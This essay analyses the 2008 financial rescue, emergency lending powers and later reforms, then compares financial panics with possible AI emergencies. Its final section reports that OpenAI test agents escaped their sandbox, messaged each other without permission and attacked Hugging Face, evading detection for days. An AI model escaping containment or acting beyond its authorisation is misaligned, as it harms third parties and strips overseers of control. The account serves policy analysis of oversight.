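Some scholars think we shouldn't expect a legislature to do much better. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), compared the financial rescue with the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and found the same sequence in both. A sudden event reveals a threat that only experts can assess, and the experts disagree. The executive has the staff and information to act first. Legislators know how little they understand, face a frightened public and cannot wait, so they grant it broad powers. Courts hear the cases months or years after the main decisions have been made.

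Posner and Vermeule argue that legislatures and courts can only adjust a crisis response at the margins. They borrow the idea from Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist of the 1920s who later joined the Nazi Party, though they set aside much of his philosophy. They reject what they call the Madisonian view, after James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution. That view holds that the executive should wait for public debate and a vote, or at most take temporary measures until the legislature meets. They answer that one has to ask who is able to manage a crisis before asking who ought to.

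Much of what happened in 2008 fits their account. Congress agreed to TARP within two weeks and expanded the powers in it. The Treasury then used those powers to help carmakers after Congress had failed to pass a bill to do so. The lawsuit over AIG's shares lasted more than six years. The trial court ruled only in 2015 that taking the shares was illegal, and it awarded no damages. An appeal court later set that finding aside without deciding whether the taking was legal.

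Other facts fit Posner and Vermeule's account less well. The House rejected the first bill while officials were warning of catastrophe, and the second bill gave the courts a role that the draft had denied them. Congress also kept the power to block the second half of the money, and in January 2009 it voted on whether to do so and chose not to. Wallach adds that the oversight bodies created by the law changed the political setting in which the Treasury worked, even where they could not give it orders. All this may amount to more than adjustment at the margins, but Posner and Vermeule do not define the margins precisely enough for 2008 to settle the matter.

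Posner and Vermeule's own comparison also shows that public distrust did restrain the government, which had to ask for permission. The Bush administration claimed much less power in 2008 than it had after 2001, when it defied several statutes outright. Posner and Vermeule attribute the difference to the popularity and credibility it had lost in between.

If legislatures can do little during a panic, the terms they set beforehand and the questions they ask afterwards matter more. That limit does not justify everything officials did. Parliament could not have debated the secret British loans in October 2008, for example, but it could have examined them in February 2009.

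### Legal acts and accepted acts

In a 2015 book published by Brookings Institution Press, Wallach found that the measures with the weakest legal basis tended to cause the least anger, which suggests that voters did not simply want officials to follow the law. He separates legality, whether the law permits an act, from legitimacy, whether the public accepts it as rightful. Three cases show the difference.

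| Action | Legal basis | Public reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee of money market funds, September 2008 | Weak | Almost no criticism |
| Buying shares in banks, October 2008 | Clear | Fierce criticism, from opposite directions |
| Letting AIG pay bonuses, March 2009 | The government believed that contracts required it | The greatest public anger of the whole crisis |

Hardly anyone in Congress asked Paulson about the money market guarantee when he testified the week after announcing it. The Treasury's purchase of bank shares drew complaints both that it had been too generous and that it had bullied the banks. On 13 October Paulson called the heads of nine large banks to Washington without telling them why. When the head of Wells Fargo objected to taking the money, Paulson reportedly warned him that his regulator would declare the bank short of capital the next day. All nine signed within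 hours.

Just after reporting a quarterly loss of $61.7 billion, the largest in American corporate history, AIG said it would pay bonuses worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The company was surviving on public money, and some of the bonuses were for the division whose contracts had brought it down. Congress had restricted bonuses at rescued firms only a month earlier, but it had exempted any due under contracts signed by 11 February 2009.

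Government lawyers saw no way to stop the bonus payments. On 19 March, a day after the bill was introduced, the House voted 328 to 93 to tax such bonuses at 90 percent. Andrew Cuomo, New York's attorney general, demanded the recipients' names and apparently threatened to publish them. Some employees received threats of violence. Recipients, including nine of the ten people with the largest bonuses, returned about $50 million, and the Senate let the tax bill drop.

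Wallach concludes that legality is neither necessary nor sufficient for legitimacy in a crisis. He says democratic support, trust in the people in charge and a belief that someone will hold them to account also help, and he finds that officials can do without legality or any one of these. In the bonus affair, the law held even though almost everyone wanted to break it. The government did not cancel the contracts, although public pressure achieved much of the same result.

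Wallach's conclusion is convincing as a description, but officials have less reason to be reassured by it than it seems. As he admits, most people pay little attention to measures like the money market guarantee. If they don't object to a complicated programme, that may be because they never understood it, not because they accepted it. The guarantee also made money. If the Treasury had lost the $50 billion, critics would surely have asked why it had used a fund for stabilising the dollar, and its answer would have sounded very weak. Officials who stretch the law, hoping to be excused if their programme succeeds, cannot guarantee that it will.

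### What voters did afterwards

Wallach cites surveys in which a majority of Americans disapproved of the rescue as a whole, and large majorities said that it mainly benefited wealthy people, large companies and banks. Senators noticed the public's disapproval. Only one had opposed Bernanke's appointment to lead the Fed in 2006, but 30 voted against him when President Obama nominated him for a second term, more than had opposed any previous nominee for the post. Wallach thinks the loss of trust might have seriously hampered the government if another financial crisis had come soon afterwards.

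Surveys like these show that people disliked the rescue, but not that it changed how they voted. The best-known evidence on voting comes from *Going to Extremes* (2016), a study by the economists Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch of more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30 percent on average, for example from 10 percent to about 13 percent. Far-left parties made no comparable gain. Governments' majorities shrank, parliaments became more divided and street protests more common. Most of these effects faded within ten years.

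The same pattern did not follow ordinary recessions, even severe ones, which suggests that voters were reacting to more than lost income. Funke and colleagues propose that people see financial crises as the result of failed policy and favouritism, and resent bailouts. That would fit the American surveys. But the study measures what happens after crises rather than after rescues, and it does not compare rescues run by independent agencies with those run by elected governments. Averages over 144 years also cannot show what would have happened in 2008 without a rescue. A deeper crisis might well have pushed more voters to the extremes, so the study is as much an argument against doing too little as against bailouts.

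### A narrower objection

The rescue was not wholly undemocratic. Elected politicians approved its most expensive parts, and a legislature that needs two weeks of argument before it can vote cannot decide overnight whether to lend to AIG. The remaining objection is that officials went on too long without a new decision from anyone elected. The Fed's emergency loans relied on consent that Congress had given decades earlier, and they could continue for years without a vote. The Bank of England stayed silent long after the danger had passed. The FDIC reversed a recent decision of Congress without having to seek its approval.

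Tucker argues that the law should set out in advance what happens when an agency reaches the limit of its powers in an emergency. Elected politicians should then decide openly whether to extend those powers, and any extension should still serve the agency's existing purpose. This would have helped with the money market guarantee, for which the Treasury had to find a legal basis in a few days. But it depends on politicians agreeing to narrow and stable mandates in calm times, which Katz and Miran doubt will happen soon.

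Katz and Miran hold that pure independence is incompatible with democracy, so every central bank has to balance freedom from short-term politics against accountability to voters. Because they regard emergency lending as political, they would make one of the Fed's governors a vice chair for crisis response. Once the president declared a financial emergency, this official would take charge of emergency lending and report directly to the White House. The authority would end after three months unless Congress renewed it, and Congress would have to vote again every six months after that.

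Giving the president control would make it clear whom to blame, but it would also let a president steer loans to political allies. The carmakers' case shows that presidents do not always respect Congress's refusal. The time limit is the better part of the proposal, but it is also risky. If Bush had declared an emergency on the day of the AIG loan, the authority would have expired in mid-December 2008, just as Congress was failing to agree on help for the carmakers. The commercial paper facility was then nearing its peak, and a failed vote to renew the authority could have restarted the panic.

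A legislature could reduce that danger by blocking new loans while letting existing ones run to their end. Britain already had a stricter rule for one of its emergency powers in 2008. The order freezing Landsbanki's assets would have lapsed after 28 days without Parliament's approval, which ministers obtained in the middle of the crisis.

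## Did later oversight and new legal limits fix the problem?

Auditors and journalists took up to three years to uncover much of what the Fed had kept quiet in 2008, and the officials involved faced few consequences. New laws ruled out another loan like AIG's, but they did not stop the Fed from lending to a wider range of borrowers in 2020, or federal agencies from protecting every depositor at two failed banks in 2023.

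Most of the changes came in the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010. It ordered GAO, Congress's audit office, to examine all the Fed's emergency lending since December 2007.

### What GAO found at the Fed

GAO's *Federal Reserve System* (2011) reported no losses on the programmes that had closed and no significant accounting problems. It was more critical of how the Fed had hired contractors, handled conflicts of interest and recorded its decisions.

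The regional Reserve Banks had paid outside firms $659.4 million under 103 contracts, and 79 percent of the fees went to firms hired without competition. More than three-quarters of the spending was on rescues of single companies, because the Reserve Banks lacked the expertise to value those companies' assets. BlackRock, an asset manager, earned $181.8 million from the three Maiden Lane companies. The Fed had to buy much of the expertise it needed from firms that managed similar assets for other clients, which weakens the claim that this expertise was already in place.

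The rush explains why the New York Fed chose PIMCO to run the commercial paper purchases a day after announcing them, but not why some no-bid contracts could have lasted ten years. Federal agencies must generally limit emergency contracts awarded without competition to one year, but that rule doesn't apply to the Reserve Banks.

On 19 September 2008, three days after the AIG loan, Geithner gave a senior New York Fed official a waiver to keep investments in AIG and General Electric while advising on help for both. The bank's ethics officer had argued that the official's work was critical, that the holdings were less than 5 percent of the official's investments, and that selling them with inside knowledge might break securities law. GAO criticized the bank's code of conduct for having specific rules about owning shares in banks but not in companies like AIG, which left officials to settle the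 question during the crisis. It did not say whether the waiver was right.

GAO found no systematic favouritism among borrowers. Of 1,376 loans in one programme for securities dealers, 50 had too little collateral, and the shortfall was about 0.1 percent of the total. But the Fed had no documents explaining why it had given special loans to affiliates of the dealers Merrill Lynch, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup. Auditors could therefore check whether the Fed had followed its rules, but not why it had made exceptions.

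The Fed had also never estimated how much all its programmes together might lose in a deeper recession. In January 2009, the New York Fed estimated that the commercial paper facility alone might lose about $35 billion, nearly three times the bank's capital.

The Fed carried out six of GAO's seven recommendations, two of them only through its pandemic lending in 2020. The seventh was for written guidance on which decisions the Reserve Banks must refer to the Fed's governors, and GAO still listed it as open in June 2021.

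### Bloomberg's lawsuit

In April and May 2008 the news company Bloomberg asked the Fed which banks had borrowed from it, how much, for how long and against what collateral. It made the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to see government records, with some exceptions. The Fed relied on an exception for confidential financial information "obtained from a person", a term that includes companies. Bloomberg sued in November 2008.

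A federal appeals court ruled for Bloomberg in *Bloomberg, L.P. v. Bd. of Governors of the Fed. Reserve Sys* (2010). It reasoned that the Fed had not obtained the details of its loans from anyone else, because a bank submits the application but the loan does not exist until the Fed approves it. The Fed warned that banks would be slower to ask for help if they expected their borrowing to be disclosed. The judges found this plausible but said the Fed should ask Congress for an exception.

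The Supreme Court refused to reconsider the ruling on 21 March 2011, according to Willkie (2011), the law firm that represented Bloomberg. Ten days later the Fed released more than 29,000 pages. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Bailout records released after writ denial* (2011) noted that bank shares then rose and treated this as evidence against the banks' warnings of harm. But the loans were more than two years old by then, so the share prices show only that late disclosure was safe. They are weak evidence of what would have happened if the Fed had named the banks in October 2008.

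Dodd-Frank had already made the Fed publish the names of borrowers from its emergency programmes on 1 December 2010. The list was useful even inside the Fed. A firm that held assets for several New York Fed programmes had told the bank it knew of no conflicts of interest, and an affiliate of the firm then borrowed from one of those programmes. The bank's ethics officer learned of the borrowing two years later, from the list.

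The names also let people compare what banks had told investors with what they owed. On 26 November 2008, the head of Bank of America told shareholders that it was one of the strongest and most stable banks in the world. It owed the Fed $86 billion at the time, according to *The Federal Reserve's 'breathtaking' $7.7 trillion bank bailout*, The Week's summary of Bloomberg's findings. The $7.7 trillion in the headline included loans the Fed had promised but not made. GAO found that emergency loans outstanding peaked at just over $1 trillion.

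Bernanke complained of "egregious errors" in the coverage and said the Fed had already disclosed the information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bernanke criticizes news reports on Fed's emergency lending* (2011). But in a memo quoted by PBS NewsHour, the Fed acknowledged that it had generally not named borrowers right away. The public knew about the programmes, but an investor in Bank of America also needed to know who was borrowing from them.

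### TARP's overseers

Congress gave TARP its own overseers from the start, so they could report while the Treasury was still spending the money. One was the Congressional Oversight Panel, chaired by Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor. It could hold hearings but could not force anyone to testify. In February 2009, months after TARP began, the panel estimated that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for assets then worth about $176 billion, a subsidy of about $78 billion. The Treasury later made a profit on its bank shares, but the estimate came early enough for Congress to question the subsidy.

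The special inspector general, Neil Barofsky, had stronger powers. His investigators could demand documents and make arrests, and they helped convict Lee Farkas, the chairman of a mortgage company, of a fraud that included an attempt to get $553 million of TARP money for Colonial Bank.

In November 2009 Barofsky reported on the banks that had bought protection from AIG. The third Maiden Lane company purchased the securities that AIG had insured for them, and the banks ended up with the full face value, about $62 billion. The New York Fed had asked eight of them to accept less, but seven refused and the Fed soon dropped the request. Congress learned from Barofsky's report how weakly officials had bargained, but the banks kept the money.

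### The new limits

| Power | In 2008 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Who could borrow under Section 13(3) | Any person or company | Only participants in a programme with broad eligibility, and no insolvent firms |
| Who had to approve | The Fed's governors | The governors and the Treasury Secretary |
| Taking assets off one company's books | Possible through a company such as Maiden Lane | Banned |
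| Naming Section 13(3) borrowers | No deadline | To congressional committees within seven days, and to the public about a year after the programme closes |
| Naming banks that take ordinary Fed loans | No deadline | After two years |
| GAO audits of emergency lending | Not allowed | Allowed, but not on whether the lending made economic sense |
| FDIC guarantees of debt across the banking system | The FDIC, the Fed and the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the president | Congress must also approve |
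| Exchange Stabilization Fund | Guaranteed money market funds | No further guarantees of money market funds |

The last change came from the October 2008 law that created TARP, and the others from Dodd-Frank. The Fed added details in a 2015 rule. At least five firms must be eligible for any programme, and no firm may use one to avoid bankruptcy. Lending stops after a year unless five governors and the Treasury Secretary agree to extend it.

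Dodd-Frank also gave officials an alternative to rescuing a large financial company. The FDIC can now take over and wind down a company that is not a bank, as it does with failed banks. The Congressional Research Service quotes Bernanke as saying that the Fed therefore no longer needed the power to lend to single firms, and that Congress had been right to remove it.

### Too tight or too loose

Bernanke was less content with the other limits. In *Firefighting* (2019), he, Geithner and Paulson argued that Congress had left officials with weaker tools for a severe panic than they had in 2008. *Managing the Next Financial Crisis* (2018), a report by the Group of Thirty, an association of senior financiers and former officials, similarly concluded that the reforms had made it easier to handle one firm's failure but harder to respond when many were in trouble at once. Geithner co-chaired the study,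 and Tucker and the New York Fed's former chief lawyer helped to write it, so several contributors were defending powers they had once used.

Their strongest example is the FDIC's guarantee of bank debt. Three agencies arranged it within days in October 2008, but they would now have to wait for Congress to approve it. The limits on the Fed are easier to get around. The Group of Thirty reports a suggestion that the Fed could open a programme to everyone on terms so harsh that only one desperate firm would apply. The group was less concerned about whether this would be legal than about Congress responding with even tighter limits.

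Jeb Hensarling, a Republican who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, thought the limits were too loose and said Dodd-Frank had "tried but failed" to control the Fed's emergency lending. The House twice passed bills to tighten the limits, but neither became law. Janet Yellen, who chaired the Fed after Bernanke, said the first bill would "essentially repeal" what remained of the Fed's ability to act in a crisis.

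### Emergency lending in 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic was the first real test of the new limits, and they did not noticeably slow the Fed. Between 17 and 23 March 2020 it announced six programmes under Section 13(3), all with the Treasury Secretary's approval. Four were versions of programmes from 2008, which saved time. The other two bought companies' bonds, which the Fed had not done in the financial crisis.

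The ban on guaranteeing money market funds also made little difference. Instead of guaranteeing the funds, the Treasury committed $10 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund to cover any losses the Fed made on a programme that lent banks money to buy the funds' assets. The money came from the same source as the earlier guarantee and helped the same investors, though it protected them indirectly.

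Congress then passed the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law that set aside up to $500 billion, mostly to absorb losses on Fed lending. The act also suspended the ban on guaranteeing money market funds. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 25 March 2020, but this is weak evidence that Congress would quickly approve a guarantee for bankers who had caused their own trouble. Few people blamed companies for the virus, while many blamed the banks for the 2008 crisis.

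The legal scholar Lev Menand (2021), in *The Federal Reserve and the Crisis of 2020*, counted sixteen Fed programmes in 2020. Six resembled a central bank's traditional work of supplying cash in a panic. The other ten supported particular kinds of borrowing, including borrowing by cities and medium-sized businesses. Menand argues that the Fed had taken on the government's task of deciding which parts of the economy should receive public credit.

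In Menand's reading, fifteen of the sixteen programmes conflicted with at least one existing law. Dodd-Frank allows emergency lending only to provide "liquidity to the financial system", and a loan to a city is hard to describe that way. But the CARES Act used the same phrase for programmes that would lend to cities and businesses. Menand accepts that the CARES Act made nearly all the Section 13(3) lending legal, because a newer and more specific law prevails over an older one, but objects that Congress changed the limits without openly saying so, which made it harder for voters to know what it had done.

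Menand also notes that securities dealers and foreign central banks borrowed more than $1 trillion from the Fed within a month, while businesses, nonprofits and cities received under $40 billion over a far longer period. These totals don't fairly measure who benefited, because much of the $1 trillion was very short-term lending, and large companies could borrow from private investors again once the Fed had promised to buy their bonds. But small firms cannot sell bonds, which partly supports Menand's view that central bank help tends to favour people who already own assets.

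The most serious gap Menand identifies is that Dodd-Frank did not cover some of the Fed's lending. In a repurchase agreement, a dealer sells the Fed a government bond and promises to buy it back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. This works like a loan, but the Fed treats it as a purchase and a sale, and it treats swap lines in much the same way. It therefore needs no approval from the Treasury Secretary for either, though together they made up most of the $1 trillion. Menand argues that the law lets the Fed buy and sell only in the open market, and that these are private deals at prices the two sides fix in advance.

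Requiring the Treasury Secretary's approval gave elected leaders more control, though not always in the way reformers might have wanted. After the November 2020 election, the outgoing Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, withdrew CARES Act money from several programmes, which limited what the next administration could do with them.

### The 2023 bank rescue

Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023, after customers tried to withdraw most of its deposits in two days. By Sunday evening the FDIC, the Fed and the Treasury had promised to fully protect all depositors at the bank and at Signature Bank in New York. They used the 1991 systemic risk exception, which Dodd-Frank had narrowed to banks that had already failed. The FDIC later estimated that covering the uninsured deposits cost about $16 billion, which it recovered through a charge on other banks, most of them large.

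That Sunday the Fed also opened a programme under Section 13(3), with the Treasury Secretary's approval and $25 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund to cover losses. It lent to banks for up to a year against government bonds and similar securities, valuing them at face value instead of market price. A bank could therefore borrow $100 against a bond that would pay $100 in ten years but would sell for only $85 because interest rates had risen. If the bank failed, the Fed could sell the bond for $85 and try to recover the other $15 from the bank's remaining assets, or hold the bond until it paid out.

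This supports Hensarling's complaint more than the Group of Thirty's. The programme was open to all banks, as Dodd-Frank requires, but the rule that collateral must be "sufficient" to protect taxpayers did little if the Fed could value $85 of collateral at $100. The low interest rate on the loans also attracted banks that were not in trouble. By late 2023 a bank could borrow from the programme, deposit the money at the Fed and earn more interest than it paid. The Fed raised the loan rate in January 2024 to stop this.

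The Group of Thirty's warning may apply better to First Republic, a third bank, which lost about $100 billion of deposits early in 2023 and failed on 1 May. A guarantee for deposits at every bank might have saved it, and the agencies probably could not have offered one without Congress. But Yellen, by then Treasury Secretary, told senators in March that she was not considering blanket insurance, so it isn't clear that the law stopped them.

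### Whether emergency powers became routine

The Fed went more than seventy years without lending to nonbanks under Section 13(3), then used the clause in three emergencies in fifteen years, the third of which began when two regional banks failed. Officials were quicker to use it each time because they could copy what they had done before.

The individual programmes did end. The Fed extended several of its 2008 programmes three times, but closed most of them on 1 February 2010. It stopped making new loans under the 2023 programme after exactly a year. But expiry dates do little to change the expectation banks and investors may still have of similar help next time.

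Most of the tools that became permanent were ones the new limits had not restricted. The Fed made its swap lines with five major central banks permanent in 2013, and in 2021 it did the same for repurchase agreements with dealers and foreign central banks. Menand compares this to adverse possession, the rule that someone who openly occupies land for long enough can become its owner. Congress has known about these loans for decades and has never voted to forbid them, but Menand argues that an agency cannot acquire a legal power that way, and that Congress should either grant the power or take it away.

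## How closely does an AI emergency resemble a financial panic?

American officials have long experience of stopping bank runs. Whether that experience would help in an AI emergency depends on what has gone wrong. There are four main possibilities:

- **A financial crash:** AI investment collapses, or AI systems trading in financial markets set off a panic.
- **An attack on vital systems:** someone uses AI to disable hospitals, power grids or payment networks.
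- **Misuse to cause mass harm:** someone uses AI to help make a biological weapon, for example.
- **Agents outside human control:** AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, do things that their developers did not intend and cannot immediately stop.

An AI emergency and a financial panic can overlap, since an attack on a bank's computers could start a run on the bank. But the tools used in 2008 apply directly only to a financial crash, and even then they would not fix everything.

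### A crash in AI investment

*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) explains how a fall in AI investment could turn into a crisis like that of 2008. J.P. Morgan analysts expect companies to invest $5 trillion in AI infrastructure over five years, and estimate that the industry would need $650 billion in annual revenue to justify it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, together took in about $17 billion in 2025. By March 2026, each had annualized revenue of about $19 billion. Revenue was growing very fast, but investors could still lose patience before it was high enough to justify the investment.

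If they did, the damage might stay mostly within the technology industry, as it did after the dot-com boom. The Nasdaq share index fell by about 80 percent between 2000 and 2002, and around 4,800 internet companies had disappeared by mid-2003. A central bank has little to do in a crash like that, because shareholders cannot demand their money back from a company and so cannot start a run.

Ramzanali fears something worse because companies are paying for much of the new infrastructure with debt that outsiders can't easily see. Meta kept the debt for its $27 billion data centre in Louisiana off its balance sheet by helping to set up a separate company that borrowed the money. Technology companies have moved at least $120 billion of debt off their books this way. Much of the money comes from private lenders, who raise it from pension funds and insurers.

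AI companies and their suppliers also own stakes in each other. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker now reports $10 billion in sales and owns a stake worth $10 billion. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses a large customer and the value of its stake at the same time.

The 2008 tools would help with some parts of an AI emergency. For example, investors might demand their money back from a fund that has made ten-year loans to data centres. If the data centres are earning enough to repay, the fund is solvent but short of cash, and a central bank could lend against its assets. If the data centres have no customers, the fund has lost money that a central bank loan would not recover. Officials would have to tell the difference quickly, which they found hard in 2008.

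Ramzanali argues that Congress should not bail out AI companies or the financial firms that lose money on them, and that any help should come with public benefits, such as shares for the government. This is persuasive for AI companies, because someone else can run a data centre after its owner goes bankrupt. Ramzanali wants the government to turn abandoned data centres into a public computing service. The argument is less persuasive for financial firms. In Ramzanali's own worst case, losses threaten insurers and investment funds, and banks stop lending to other industries. Officials who refused all help at that point would risk repeating what happened after Lehman failed.

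### Runs at machine speed

AI could also cause a panic by changing how investors behave. Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada expect AI to make small market shocks milder and large ones worse. A crisis that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use a model in which each investor decides whether to run or stay. The financial system fails if the share of investors who run is larger than it can withstand. AI investors who run always get out in time, but human investors sometimes don't. To be safe, the system must be able to withstand the exit of at least this share of investors:

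(c ÷ b) × [(1 − µ) × p + µ]

Here c is the cost of staying invested, b is what staying pays if there is no crisis, µ is the share of investors that are AI systems, and p is the chance that a human who runs gets out in time. Suppose c is half of b and p is 60 percent. If all the investors are human, the system is safe as long as it can survive 30 percent of them leaving. If half are AI systems, it must be able to survive 40 percent leaving, and if all are, 50 percent. The formula shows how faster investors can make a market more fragile even if nobody has new information, but not how large the effect would be in a real market.

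Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that central bankers could meet and vote in time. They propose lending that starts automatically when prices fall by a set amount, on terms known beforehand. The promise alone might prevent a run. Suppose a firm owes 90 and could raise only 85 in a forced sale. If its lenders knew that the central bank would lend 92 against its assets, none of them would gain by withdrawing their money first.

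They also warn that AI may learn to anticipate and get around fixed rules, such as those that halt trading when prices fall too far. Automatic central bank loans are just as predictable, but expecting one gives investors a reason to stay, whereas expecting a trading halt gives them a reason to sell before it begins.

The harder problem is that a price trigger would start the lending whether prices fell because of a panic or a real loss. If the assets are worth only 85, the central bank has lent 92 against them without anyone checking their value. Firms could also take more risk because they know exactly when help will come. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, suggest fixing collateral rules in advance and lending less than the collateral is worth. Lending less would protect the central bank but make the promise less effective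 at stopping a run. They also think the lending might have to cover non-bank firms. In the United States, Section 13(3) requires the Fed's governors and the Treasury Secretary to approve such programmes, so Congress would probably have to change the law before a price trigger could start them.

### How the other emergencies differ

The table compares the panic of 2008 with the three kinds of AI emergency that do not start in financial markets.

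| | Panic of 2008 | Attack on vital systems | Misuse to cause mass harm | Agents outside human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days | Hours to days | Perhaps weeks for a disease | Days in the best-known case, possibly less |
| Known remedy | Lend, guarantee debts, add capital | Repair the flaw and restore the systems | Depends on the weapon, and may not exist yet | Shut the agents down, if someone still controls the computers they run on |
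| Who has the expertise and data | Central banks and regulators, with large gaps | Security companies, cyber agencies and the victims | Health and security agencies, and AI developers | Mainly the developer |
| Whether the threat adapts | Investors do, but a credible promise calms them | Attackers look for another way in | The people behind it can, and a disease can evolve | Agents can, and may hide what they are doing |
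| Whether officials can undo a mistaken response | Mostly, because borrowers repay loans | Often, but services stop in the meantime | Only partly, because closures and quarantines do lasting damage | Usually, but people who rely on the model lose it for a time |
| Shared interest between states | Strong among large economies | Weak if a state is behind the attack | Strong in ending the harm, weak over who is to blame | Strong in principle, weaker if caution would help a rival |

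Speed is probably the least important difference. In May 2017, WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. Officials can prepare to act within hours, as they did for AIG. Whether they have a remedy matters more. Chatham House notes that WannaCry exploited a known software flaw, and that an independent researcher stopped it that evening by buying a web address. COVID-19, by contrast, had no vaccine at first. If someone used AI to create a new disease, officials might have expertise, legal powers and plenty of money, but no treatment.

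Investors' reactions to the government's measures in 2008 also helped. Once the Treasury had guaranteed money market funds, most people had no reason to withdraw their money. An attacker who learns of a new defence, by contrast, has a strong incentive to look for a gap in it. Danielsson and Uthemann call this the defender's dilemma, because the attacker needs to find only one weakness while the defender must watch the whole system.

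Mistaken interventions also did less harm in 2008. If the Fed lent to a firm that turned out not to need the money, the firm paid it back with interest. During WannaCry, some British hospital organisations switched off their own systems because they had not received central advice early enough. They could turn the systems back on later, but patients had already missed appointments and operations. An order to shut down a widely used AI model could cause similar harm, which would grow as more people depended on the model.

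The Fed had a selfish reason to help foreign central banks, since a shortage of dollars in Europe would also have hurt American markets. States don't share an interest like this if one of them is behind an attack. Investigators later linked the WannaCry attack, for example, to a North Korean group.

### Whether an agency can create safety

The most important difference may be that no agency can create safety the way a central bank can create the money people demand in a panic. The Treasury calmed investors in money market funds with a guarantee and never paid a claim on it, but a government's promise has no effect on a virus or on malicious software.

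In 2008 the Fed could keep lending if the first amount was too small, but supplies of most other things run out. If a government has stored spare equipment for 20 power stations and an attack damages 50, it cannot get the other 30 sets that week, even with an emergency vote. The Fed's loans did not solve the whole problem either, because the banks also needed capital and investors did not trust them again until the stress tests of 2009. But the loans gave officials several more months to respond.

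A government can also gain time by disconnecting a network or ordering a company to turn off a model, which is closer to closing the banks than to lending to them. American officials gave orders to AI companies in 2026. But turning off a model works only if someone still controls it, and no company can recall copies that others have downloaded. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote the state's AI safety law, told Mission Local that anyone can already download and alter countless AI models.

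The difference therefore applies to the direct harm, but not to the fear that follows. If an attack shut down one bank's computers, customers of other banks might rush to withdraw their money, and a central bank could stop that run as central banks did in 2008. The tools of 2008 could limit the financial damage from any kind of AI emergency, but they could not end an attack like this one.

### Two earlier comparisons

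Chatham House argues that the 2008 response succeeded because four conditions held at once: the crisis hurt all the major economies, the institutions to deal with it already existed, experts understood the causes, and a few officials had the authority to act. The response to COVID-19 failed by comparison because governments disputed where the disease came from, many people distrusted the experts, and countries competed for vaccines. The response to the WannaCry cyberattack falls in between. Chatham House credits Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre with coordinating the response at home, but finds that the attack led to little international cooperation.

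The four conditions are a sensible list of what helps, but three cases cannot show which of them mattered. Chatham House also judges success sometimes by whether the damage was limited and sometimes by whether lasting reform followed, such as the new banking rules after 2008. WannaCry did well on reform in Britain, even though the attack cost the country's health service £92 million and a researcher working alone stopped it. The chapter also says that the success of the 2008 response "remains disputed", which is hard to reconcile with its explanation of why the response succeeded.

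The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, took a gloomier view of 2008. In 2013 it asked the researcher Jonah Sinick how well policymakers had handled events that resembled the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* used six criteria.

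| What MIRI expected of AGI | How far the 2008 crisis matched |
|---|---|
| The threat arrives at an unpredictable time | Well, although financial crises recur |
| The world has little experience of it | Poorly, because earlier crises differed mainly in size |
| A good outcome needs global coordination | Fairly well, although the main problem was within one country |
| Preparing takes a lot of careful work in advance | Sinick could not tell |
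| Policymakers have strong personal reasons to solve it | Partly, because their reputations were at stake but their lives were not |
| Failure would be a global disaster | Partly, because the harm was large but much smaller |

Sinick concluded that the decisions leading up to the crisis were a small but significant reason to doubt that policymakers would handle AI well. People in power had been overconfident and ignored unlikely dangers, and some risks went unaddressed because no agency considered them its job. The study was brief and drew largely on one book, Alan Blinder's *After the Music Stopped*, so it deserves only the small weight that MIRI gave it.

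The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because MIRI judged how well officials prevented the crisis and Chatham House judged how well they responded to it. The same agencies could be bad at prevention and good at response. Which study is more relevant to an AI emergency depends on how much of the damage a good response can repair. Governments can recover much of what they lend in a financial crash, so Chatham House's evidence is useful there. Misuse of AI could cause mass deaths, which nobody can undo, so MIRI's evidence about prevention is more relevant to it.

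MIRI's study also casts doubt on Chatham House's claim that the causes of the 2008 crisis were clear. It lists seven causes that Blinder identified, including inflated house prices, heavy borrowing, weak regulation and bad credit ratings, and Sinick called them "diffuse". Experts understood how runs spread but didn't know where the losses were. Danielsson and Uthemann add that nobody had collected the data that would have revealed the danger, and that the law often prevented agencies from combining the data they did have.

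Experts may lack even a general understanding of how emergencies involving AI agents unfold. Central bankers in 2008 could draw on more than a century of experience with bank runs, but the first large public case of AI agents attacking another company on their own came only in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages without permission, and around 700 of them joined the attack.

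Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, took most of these dates from OpenAI's own investigation:

- May: The activity that led to the break-in began, and OpenAI detected some of it.
- 8 July: The main attack began. Hugging Face's records put the start a day later, according to Fortune (2026).
- 11 to 13 July: The attack reached its peak and ended.
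- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
- 19 July: An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert.
- 20 July: OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.
- 21 July: OpenAI told the public.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, using its own AI-assisted monitoring. It shut the agents out of its systems days before OpenAI made the connection, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But only OpenAI could turn the agents off. OpenAI (2026) says it later deactivated the unreleased model that had led the attack.

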